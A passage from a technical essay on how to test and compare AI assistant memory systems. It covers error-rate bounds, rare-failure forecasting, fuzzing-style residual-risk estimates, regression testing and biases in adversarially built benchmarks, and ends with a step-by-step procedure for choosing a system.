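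Testing cannot support the last claim for a language model, because there are more possible conversations than anyone could run, and the same conversation can produce different answers. But some parts of a memory store are ordinary program code, so an engineer may be able to prove that the search function never returns one user's entries to another, whatever the model does with the entries it receives.

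### No failures in 500 tests

Suppose an assistant makes no errors on 500 questions drawn independently and at random from users' requests. If its true error rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^{500}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{500}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/500}\approx 0.006$$

A result of no failures in 500 tests is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.6%, or 6,000 failures in a million similar requests. If the rate were higher, at least 95% of such 500-test runs would include a failure. When no test fails, this upper bound is approximately $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of tests, so lowering it to one in a million would take about three million tests. A single failure in the 500 raises the bound to about 0.9%.

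Questions about the same conversation, like those in LoCoMo, are not independent, so 500 questions about ten conversations may provide little more evidence than ten tests. If a system shows no failures in ten conversations, the 95% upper bound on the share of conversations in which it would fail is still 26%.

The bound also grows if the checker accepts wrong answers. A judge model that accepts a share $f$ of them multiplies the bound by $1/(1-f)$. At the 62.81% that Penfield Labs measured, the bound would rise from 0.6% to 1.6%.

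A careful statement of the result includes the source of the questions: "The assistant made no errors on 500 questions sampled at random from March's requests, so its error rate on such requests is probably below 0.6%." If people start using the assistant for something else in April, this bound no longer applies.

### Small error rates over many reads

An agent on a long project may read its memory hundreds of times. If each read is right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that 1,000 reads are all right is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. To have a 99% chance of getting all 1,000 right, the agent would need an error rate of about one in 100,000 reads. By the $3/n$ rule, the evaluator would need about 300,000 tests without an error to show a rate that low.

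The reads need not all be equally risky. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the general formula for the chance of at least one failure in $n$ requests, where request $i$ fails with probability $p_i$:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If each of 10,000 requests independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. Jones and colleagues also found in their experiments that the overall risk could be high even though no single request was likely to produce a failure.

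At the same error rate, clustered errors affect fewer projects than independent ones. Suppose the same 0.1% of reads fail, but all the failures come from one project in every thousand, whose corrupted store makes every read fail. Then 99.9% of projects finish without a memory error, compared with 37% when errors are independent. Single-read accuracy is identical in both cases, so an evaluator who cares about whole projects has to test whole projects.

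### From a failure to a rate in use

A condition that makes a system fail 60% of the time has little effect on the overall error rate if the condition is rare. If it occurs in 0.1% of requests, it adds $0.6 \times 0.001$, or 0.06 percentage points. A system that errs on 3% of other requests would then have an overall error rate of about 3.06%. A benchmark of 500 randomly chosen requests would have a 61% chance of including no requests with that condition.

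The same condition causes 600 failures per million requests, and they may all fall on a few users. How much that matters depends on what goes wrong, since a poor restaurant suggestion is a nuisance but a forgotten allergy could injure someone.

Failures found by a search have no such rate attached, because the search chose the cases. To turn test results into a rate for ordinary use, the evaluator has to weight each input by how much more or less often it occurs in use than in the test. With $D$ as the distribution of inputs in use and $Q$ as the distribution in the test, the method known as importance sampling, which Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, apply to language models, gives

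$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[v(x,f)=0]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}\,\big(1-v(x,f)\big)\right]$$

Suppose half of the 200 cases in a test have a rare condition. Of the 100 cases with the condition, 60 fail, and 2 of the 100 ordinary cases fail, so the raw failure rate is 31%. In use, only 0.1% of cases have the condition, not 50%, so each failure with the condition gets a weight of 0.002 and each ordinary failure gets a weight of 1.998. The weighted total is 4.116 failures in 200 cases, or 2.06%.

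Nearly all of that estimate comes from the two ordinary failures. Two failures in 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 7%, so this test measures the overall error rate imprecisely. It does measure the failure rate under the rare condition well.

Reweighting also requires the tester to know $Q(x)$, the probability that the test would produce a given input. The tester can calculate this when a program draws inputs with fixed probabilities, like the one that makes flip-flop strings. In a tree search or an evolutionary search, each input depends on earlier results, and $Q(x)$ is usually impossible to work out.

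Testers can get around this by using the failure mode the search revealed instead of the search's own cases. They describe the condition that triggers the failure, write new cases that fit the description, and measure the failure rate on those. They then read a random sample of real requests and count how many fit. If 5 of 5,000 requests fit, the share is 0.1%, with a 95% interval from 0.03% to 0.23%. If the system fails on 60% of the new cases, the condition adds between 0.02 and 0.14 percentage points to the error rate. This method works only if a reader can recognise the condition without running the system. An evaluator with no access to real requests can report the 60% failure rate but not how often the failure occurs in use.

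### Counts of failures and the effort behind them

*Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) studied how the number of failures found grows with effort. A fuzzer is a program that tests software by generating huge numbers of inputs and checking for crashes. In data from almost 300 open-source programs, each doubling of the number of machines added a roughly constant number of new bugs, so a tester might need twice as many machines to find one more bug in the same time. But twice as many machines found the known bugs again in half the time.

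Böhme and Falk estimated the results for larger fleets of machines by rescaling the times recorded in their experiments, without running those fleets. They also assumed that machines could share their findings without overhead, so finding new bugs probably takes more machines than they estimated.

The pattern arises because random testing finds common failures first and leaves the rare ones. If three failure modes affect one input in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, each takes about ten times as many tests to find as the one before.

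A count of twelve failure modes in system A and nine in system B is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests were run on each. If each doubling of the number of tests reveals one more failure mode, a tester who ran eight times as many tests on A would expect to find three more in A even if the systems were equally good. The comparison needs the same number of tests, the same search method and the same rule for deciding when two failures count as one mode.

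### What an unsuccessful search rules out

The $3/n$ bound does not apply to a guided search that finds no failures, because the search does not draw its tests independently from ordinary use. A thousand guided tests without a failure therefore do not show that the error rate in ordinary use is below 0.3%.

The result also covers only inputs that the search could have produced. Even if the invented search about parking bays had found no failures, the system might still fail when a user mentions the new bay in passing while complaining about the lift. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) states the same limit for fuzzing, where all statistical claims hold only for inputs that the fuzzer can generate from its starting files.

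A search can miss failures even among the cases it can reach, because it may settle on unpromising ones. Jones and colleagues point out that optimised searches can make this error and can also find failures too rare ever to occur in practice. A tester can check a search's sensitivity by running it on a copy of the memory store with a planted fault, such as silently dropping every indirect retraction. If the search misses this fault, its failure to find anything in the real system is weak evidence that it has none.

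### Repeated runs of the same prompt

Most language models pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. A system that fails a prompt 10% of the time has a 73% chance of passing it three times in a row, a 12% chance of passing it 20 times in a row, and a 0.5% chance of passing it 50 times in a row.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) measured the effect with about 225 prompts from a safety benchmark and four models. Broadwater first ran each prompt three times at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove the random choice of words, and 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure. Broadwater then ran the same prompts 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Some prompts that had looked safe now failed occasionally, even at temperature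 zero. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate settled only after 20 to 50 runs. Models with similar scores on the three-run test had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two.

Broadwater concludes that tests with few runs systematically underestimate the risk. They do underestimate how many prompts can fail, because the number observed to fail can only rise with more runs. But if runs are independent, three runs per prompt give the right average failure rate over many prompts, although the estimate for any one prompt is very rough.

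These prompts test whether a model gives unsafe replies, so the failure rates don't measure memory. But repeated runs would also be useful in memory tests, because they can distinguish systems that get the same benchmark score. For example, two assistants might each score 90%, but one always fails the same 10% of questions, while the other fails every question 10% of the time. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer would raise the second assistant's score to about 99% and leave the first at 90%. However, someone may be able to find and fix the cause of the first assistant's failures.

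Rerunning only the final question on a saved copy of the memory store shows how much variation comes from the search and the answering model. The tester can see variation in what gets written to the store only by replaying the whole history.

To estimate an overall error rate on a fixed budget, running many questions once each gives a more precise answer than running a few questions many times. Five hundred runs of one prompt without a failure put an upper bound of 0.6% on that prompt's failure rate, but they leave every other prompt untested.

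### Estimating the probability of a rare output

If an error occurs once in 100 million inputs, random sampling will almost never produce an example. Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, compared methods for estimating such probabilities from far fewer runs. They used small Transformers with one, two and four layers, and defined the rare event as the model choosing a particular next token. They selected tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. They then used each method to estimate those probabilities from 65,536 runs.

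Two of the methods use importance sampling. They look for inputs that make the target token more likely, sample heavily from those and reweight the results. One adjusts each position in the input separately, and the other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time. Both fail if the search finds no input that produces the token, because the estimate is then zero.

The other two methods need no example of the failure, because they extrapolate from the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs. The better one splits the model's final internal state into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It assumes the parts are also independent and pairs every first part with every second part. A sample of $n$ inputs yields $n^2$ artificial states, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. Wu and Hilton explain the appeal of this approach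 with a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is practically impossible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy if one treats the output as random.

In the tests, both importance sampling methods beat splitting and recombining, which beat extrapolating from a bell curve. The extrapolation did barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. Of the two importance sampling methods, adjusting positions separately worked better on the smaller models and the random walk worked better on the larger ones, perhaps because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

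The scores are hard to translate into a margin of error. Wu and Hilton measure accuracy with a loss that depends on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7 and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, so the measure penalizes underestimates, which give false reassurance, more heavily. Before scoring, they also adjust each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities of other tokens. Someone testing a real system would not have these known probabilities, so their estimates would probably be less accurate.

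The assumptions also differ greatly from the conditions of a memory test. The tester must know the probability of every input, and in these experiments each token was drawn independently of the others, which produces strings that no user would write. If a program simulates the user, the tester could state the probability of events such as updates and retractions, but not of the wording if a language model writes it. The failure must also be a single token. Wu and Hilton name the restrictions on the inputs and on the failure as the main limits of their experiments.

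### Forecasting from a smaller sample

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, studied a more practical version of the problem, in which they test about a thousand requests and forecast the worst of the next 90,000. Like a search that scores near failures, their method starts from each request's probability of failure instead of a single pass or fail result.

The method has four steps:

1. Measure the failure probability $p$ of every request in the sample.
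2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of requests that exceed it.
4. Extend the line to rarer requests and convert the scores back to probabilities.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many distributions. The line means that $-\ln p$ shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 questions about users' addresses, one in 100 has a failure probability of at least 0.1% and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. Then $-\ln p$ falls from 6.9 to 4.6, which is two thirds of its earlier value. Multiplying by two thirds again gives 3.07, so the worst of 10,000 questions should fail about 4.6% of the time. The forecast is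 13% for 100,000 questions and 26% for a million.

The main experiments tested whether requests written by another model could get Claude models to give instructions for making dangerous substances. Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

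Those large factors are partly due to tiny probabilities, since the researchers measured the chance of one exact sentence. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale word anywhere in them. The average error was only a factor of 1.5, and forecasts of whether the worst request would fail in more than half of its runs were right 75% of the time.

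The method assumes that later requests come from the same distribution as the sample, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt or users who find new uses for the system. It relies on just ten requests, so its results can vary with the sample drawn. It also takes many runs when the tester has to estimate each probability by repetition. A thousand questions with 100 runs each take 100,000 runs, and the system must fail at least once on at least ten of the questions to give usable scores.

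Jones and colleagues did not test memory, and their forecast would probably miss some memory failures. System A in the earlier example failed only on facts that had changed twice. If a sample contained no such facts, all its failure probabilities would be zero, and the forecast would have no gradual rise to extend. The method suits failures that gradually become more likely, for example as decoys grow more similar to the needed fact.

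### Estimating the failures not yet found

Böhme approaches undiscovered failures the way ecologists approach undiscovered species. An ecologist who has caught 1,000 insects and found many species represented by a single specimen can expect to find more species. If every species has turned up dozens of times, few are left. The Good-Turing estimator turns this into a number. If $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in $n$ samples, the chance that the next sample belongs to a new kind is about

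$$\hat U=\frac{f_1}{n}$$

In Böhme's main example, a fuzzer tested an image-processing library, and each "species" combined a path through the library's code with whether the input crashed it. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had taken 447 paths exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was about 8 in 10 million. No input had caused a crash, and the first crash would count as a new species, so Böhme treats the estimate as an upper bound on the chance that the next input will cause a crash.

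A related formula estimates the total number of species, including those not yet seen. It gives about 6,400 paths from the figures at 12 hours and about 5,200 from those at 24 hours. The fuzzer had found 5,392 by the end of the week, so the first estimate was probably too high and the second was too low. Forecasts of how much of the program's code the fuzzer would reach were more accurate. Eight of the eleven were within one percentage point, but the forecasts did not predict a sudden jump of about 12 points.

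For memory, the kinds could be failure modes. If a tester runs 2,000 randomly drawn conversations and six failure modes appear exactly once each, the chance of finding a new one in the next conversation is about 0.3%. The estimate depends on how the tester groups the failures. For example, many of ProbeLLM's failure cases fitted no group, and counting each as a separate mode would raise the estimate greatly.

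When testing finds no failures, the number of failure modes seen once is zero, so the estimate is also zero and uninformative. Böhme avoids this by counting harmless behaviour too. A tester could do the same with a memory store by recording which entries it adds, merges, overwrites and returns. But the approach relies on the hypothesis that rare behaviour already seen is a guide to behaviour not yet seen. A language model can give a wrong answer after the same store operations that led to a right one, and in that case a scarcity of new operations is little evidence about undiscovered errors.

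The estimator also assumes that the chance of hitting each kind of error stays fixed, but in a guided search that chance rises as the search learns. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this problem adaptive bias and develops corrected estimators for it.

*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) addresses a different flaw. A single input can reach hundreds of new pieces of code at once, because one leads to the next. In the paper's example, the hundredth input raises the number of pieces seen only once from 4 to 1,021, and the Good-Turing estimate jumps to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. The paper's estimator instead counts the inputs that contain something seen only once. Three of the 100 inputs do, so the estimate is 3%. A tester who records many behaviours per conversation should likewise count the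 conversations that contain a behaviour seen only once.

On seven of eight real programs, the Good-Turing estimator's average error was larger than the true value. The new estimator's error was typically about a fifth as large. Both did far worse at estimating the chance of finding a bug, which Lee and Böhme tested on four programs with bugs. The new estimator's average error was 39 to 348 times the true chance, and Good-Turing's was 124 to 3,557 times. Because most new code contains no bug, this kind of upper bound overestimates the chance of finding one. That is safer than underestimating it, but it can lead a tester to keep searching when little is left to find.

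Checking such estimates on large programs is difficult because nobody knows the true number of reachable behaviours. In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) plan to test twelve estimators on generated programs whose reachable code is known, and on 32 real programs while varying the length of the time slots used to group inputs. The grouping is arbitrary, so a reliable estimator should give about the same total with 15-minute slots as with 60-minute ones. A memory tester could run a similar check by grouping results first by conversation and then by user. If the estimated number of failure modes changes a lot between the two groupings, neither estimate is reliable enough to report.

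## Reusing the failures that were found

Suppose a tester has confirmed the parking-bay failure and cut it down to four messages. A user who had bay 14 mentioned that Tom had taken it over, but the assistant still says she has bay 14. The team can use this case to guide a repair, rerun it after later changes, add it to training data or put it in a benchmark. How the team has used the case affects what it can conclude if the assistant later passes.

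### Repairs and regression tests

A single pass after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked. If the case used to fail in 60% of runs, it would pass once 40% of the time without any repair, but five times in a row only 1% of the time. Five passes therefore suggest that the repair changed how the system handles this case. They don't show whether the system handles other retractions correctly, or whether the repair caused harm elsewhere. For example, the repair might make the store delete a fact whenever a colleague's name appears near it. To catch this, the tester can add a similar case in which the fact still holds, such as one where the user says "Tom is borrowing my bay this Friday."

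A regression test is a case that the system once failed and that the team reruns after each change. If it passes, the failure has probably not come back. A perfect score on 200 regression tests does not mean the system is 100% accurate, because the team worked on these cases until they passed.

Language models also fail such tests by chance. If a healthy system passes each of 200 cases 99% of the time, at least one case will fail in 87% of complete runs. The team can run each case three times, then run it ten more times if any of those three runs fails. A healthy case will fail two or more of the ten extra runs only 0.4% of the time. A case that has gone back to failing 60% of the time will almost always fail at least two of them. The first three runs would miss such a case only 6% of the time.

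### Fresh and withheld variants

To check whether a repair works beyond the original case, the tester needs new cases of the same kind. Fresh variants come from the program that produced the failure, with new names, bay numbers and decoys. Withheld variants come from a source not involved in finding or repairing the failure, such as a colleague who has not seen the templates. The colleague might write about a gym locker and have the user say, "I handed the key back when I left."

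An invented repair might give these results:

| Test | Right before the repair | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Original case, run 10 times | 4 | 10 |
| 100 fresh variants | 38 | 95 |
| 100 withheld variants | 42 | 44 |
| 100 twins in which the fact still holds | 97 | 78 |

The system now handles the program's phrasing of a retraction, but it is hardly better at retractions in general, and it has started to misclassify loans as retractions. With only the first two rows, the team would have called the repair a success. If the team uses the withheld variants to improve the repair, they will no longer be withheld, and the next check will need a new source.

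### Failures as training data

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used a model's failures both to train new models and to test them. The task was natural language inference, as in the stress tests by Naik and colleagues. A paid writer received a passage and a label, such as "contradiction", and tried to write a sentence that fitted the label but the target model would misjudge. Writers saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and had five tries per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds. When a sentence fooled the model, at least two other people had to confirm its label.

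The test sets, with 1,000 to 1,200 sentences each, contained only confirmed failures. The training sets also included sentences that the model had judged correctly. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger target model on the new data and repeated the process. The first target was BERT, and the targets in rounds two and three were groups of RoBERTa models, a stronger relative of BERT. Confirmed failures fell from 18% of the sentences in round one to 8% in round two, and were 9% in round three, which used more varied texts.

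BERT's scores show how far training on one round helped with the others. Guessing gives 33%.

| BERT's training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| Ordinary data and round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% |
| Ordinary data and rounds 1–2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
| Ordinary data and rounds 1–3 | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% |

The model scored zero on the round 1 test because the test was built from sentences it had gotten wrong. The last column is more informative. Training on round 1 raised the round 3 score by only half a point, and the large gain came when BERT trained on round 3 data.

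Nie and colleagues also kept all sentences by some writers out of the training data. Models trained on all three rounds scored 3 to 5 points lower on these sentences than on the full test, a difference they call negligible. However, models trained only on ordinary data scored about the same on both, so the models trained on all three rounds may have partly learned the habits of the writers in their training data.

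Those earlier stress tests came from another source, so they provide an outside check on the training. Training on the three rounds raised RoBERTa's score on numerical reasoning from 62% to 81%, but changed its scores on negation and word overlap by less than a point. About a third of the failures that Nie and colleagues examined from the first two rounds involved numbers, so the training helped most with a skill that many of those failures involved. The retraining after Adaptive Distraction had no such check.

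Training only on failures can also damage performance on ordinary inputs. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) cites a question-answering study in which this happened, and in which mixing failures with ordinary questions avoided it. A team that trains on failures therefore has to rerun the ordinary benchmark as well as the variants.

### Ranking systems on one system's failures

Dynabench, a public platform, extended this way of collecting questions to question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech. Kiela and colleagues argued that models reach high scores on ordinary benchmarks too quickly, and that worst-case performance matters more than average performance for critical systems.

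Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, objected to using such questions to rank models. An invented example shows the problem. Two memory systems answer 1,000 questions:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 750 | 150 |
| A wrong | 50 | 50 |

System A scores 90% on a test of 1,000 questions, and system B scores 80%. If a tester then builds a "hard" benchmark from the 100 questions that A got wrong, A scores 0% on it and B scores 50%, although neither system has changed. If the tester had used B's 200 failures instead, B would have scored 0% and A 75%.

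Keeping every question that A or B failed restores their order, because the tester removes only questions that both got right. On the 250 questions left, A scores 60% and B 20%. But suppose a new system, C, correctly answers 700 of the removed questions and 200 of the remaining 250. C matches A's overall score of 90% but beats it by 80% to 60% on the hard benchmark, because the 50 questions that only C gets wrong have been removed. Bowman and Dahl warn that this rewards models that are "different without being better". They also point out that the selection can remove all the questions testing a skill that the target model has mastered. A memory benchmark built from the failures of a store that handles single updates well might not test single updates at all.

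Something similar happened in *Adversarial NLI*. The RoBERTa model that round 2's target models were based on scored 19.3% on that round's test, while BERT, also trained on round 1, scored 32.6%. On MultiNLI, RoBERTa scored 91% and BERT 86%. BERT's round 2 score is about chance, so its lead there doesn't indicate greater ability.

### Experiments with eighteen target models

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested how much the choice of target model affects how models rank. They filtered four existing datasets with AFLite, which trains many simple classifiers to predict the answer to each question from a target model's internal representation of it, then removes the questions that the classifiers usually get right. They ran the filter with each of 18 target models, then scored separately trained versions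 of all 18 on each filtered set.

Stronger targets produced harder sets for nearly all the models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest target. The rankings also changed with the target. A model usually fell several places, and never rose, when the filter used the pretrained model it was built on.

Some of the reshuffling has causes other than bias. After filtering with strong targets, the MultiNLI scores lay between about 35% and 45%, so a few questions could move a model several places in the ranking. The filter also disproportionately kept questions whose labels human annotators had disagreed about, and some of those labels may be wrong.

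There is less evidence about questions that people write to fool a model. Phang and colleagues could examine only two models targeted this way, BERT and RoBERTa. On rounds 2 and 3 of *Adversarial NLI*, most models scored about as well as guessing, while RoBERTa scored markedly worse. The researchers still consider adversarial sets usable, but advise against measuring a set's difficulty with the model that helped to build it.

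### Replies to the objection and recent tests

Kiela and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism. They propose using several target models with different designs, scoring new models on every past round as well as the latest, and adding ordinary questions. They compare dropping earlier rounds to throwing away old software tests after writing new ones. They assume that a varied group of good models can reasonably stand in for future models, but concede that nothing guarantees this. Repeated rounds are also expensive. Each *Adversarial NLI* example cost about $1.00, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for the older datasets.

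*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of difficult academic questions, accepted a question with a short exact answer only if every model in a group that included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 got it wrong. Testing against several models avoids singling out one, but it lowers the whole group's scores relative to those of models released later.

Recent studies suggest that selecting questions by one model's failures often doesn't carry over to other models. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, removed questions from a Ukrainian judges' exam that Claude Haiku 4.5 could answer from the options alone. When shown only the options for the remaining questions, Haiku scored 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing, but GPT-5.6 scored 52%. *MedPRMBench* (2026) built a hard subset with four filters, one of which kept only medical problems that GPT-4o-mini had failed eight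 times out of eight. Nine leading models scored on average only 1.5 points lower on this subset than on the full test.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) removed questions that at least two of three screening models could answer without the accompanying passage. Qwen3-8B, which was not used for screening, then scored 33% without the passage, compared with 25% for guessing. Qwen3-8B is a small model, so a stronger one might still find more clues. The paper excludes the three screening models from its results for this dataset and reports the other eight. *RankJudge* (2026) provides some support for excluding such models. In its test of judge models, changing which model wrote the conversations affected that model's own ranking but hardly changed the order of the other 19.

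A harder test need not change how models rank if the choice of questions doesn't depend on one model's mistakes. *MMGist* (2026) cut a pool of 23,250 image questions to 7,262 by removing those that were very easy or that models could answer without properly using the image. The average score of 27 models fell by 20 points, but the rank correlation between their scores on the two sets was 0.98.

Testers can also make the whole task harder instead of selecting individual questions. For *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) revised 23 reasoning tasks until two Gemini models each scored below 70% on every one. The tasks were also hard for other models, though the Gemini models' weaknesses could still have influenced which kinds of difficulty the researchers added. To compare memory stores, a tester could add decoys until two or three stores begin to fail, then generate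 new questions with that many decoys, so that no question is included because one store happened to get it wrong.

Scores on ordinary and adversarial questions should be reported separately, because the ranking of systems can depend on how the two are weighted. *Dynaboard* (2021) describes the Dynabench leaderboard, which combines inference models' scores on both kinds of question using weights that each task's owners can set. In the invented example, averaging the full test and A's failures equally would give B 65% and A 45%.

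Bowman and Dahl suggest using adversarial questions in a different way, in a periodic competition that compares how hard it is to find valid failures in each system. Nie and colleagues had recorded a similar measure, the average time their writers needed per confirmed failure, which was 199 seconds in round 1 and 355 in round 2. None of these studies tested memory stores, but a team could check for the bias by building one set from A's failures and another from B's, then seeing whether A and B rank differently on the two sets.

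### A procedure for choosing or releasing a memory system

1. Before running any system, draw a random sample of real requests, or choose the benchmark closest to the intended use. Every candidate answers the same questions, and these scores form the main comparison.

2. Search every candidate for failures with the same method and budget. Write a description of each confirmed failure mode, generate fresh cases from it, and run all the candidates on them. A weakness found in A then also counts against B if B has it. Report these failure rates by mode, in a separate table, along with results from a diagnostic dataset such as MemFail.

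3. Check that each failure concerns memory before using it to compare systems. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a checklist for benchmark designers, recommends looking for causes other than the skill under test, such as a misread answer format. Questions that every system fails need a person's attention too, because the answer key may be wrong. *ARCH-B* (2026) sends such questions to manual review.

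4. Keep a list of known failures for the chosen system. Each entry needs the shortened case, the condition that triggers it, its failure rate on fresh cases, an estimate of how common the condition is in use, and the likely harm. If the harm is serious enough, it can rule out a system with the best average.

5. Repair what is worth repairing, and test each repair on the original case, fresh variants, withheld variants and twins. Then score the chosen system on new ordinary questions. As *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) explains, sorting systems by score selects for good luck as well as ability, so the winner's first score is probably a little too high.

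6. Run the regression tests after every change, including changes to prompts and to the number of entries the store returns. Repeat the main comparison and the search when the team replaces the answering model, the embedding model or the way the store writes and deletes entries. The same applies when users' histories grow longer than those in the test, or when people start using the system for a new purpose. A new failure reported by a user calls for fresh variants of that failure first, and for a wider search if many of them fail.

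7. When every candidate passes fresh and withheld variants of an old failure, drop that failure from the comparison, since it no longer separates the systems. Keep a few of its cases as regression tests, because a later change can bring the failure back.
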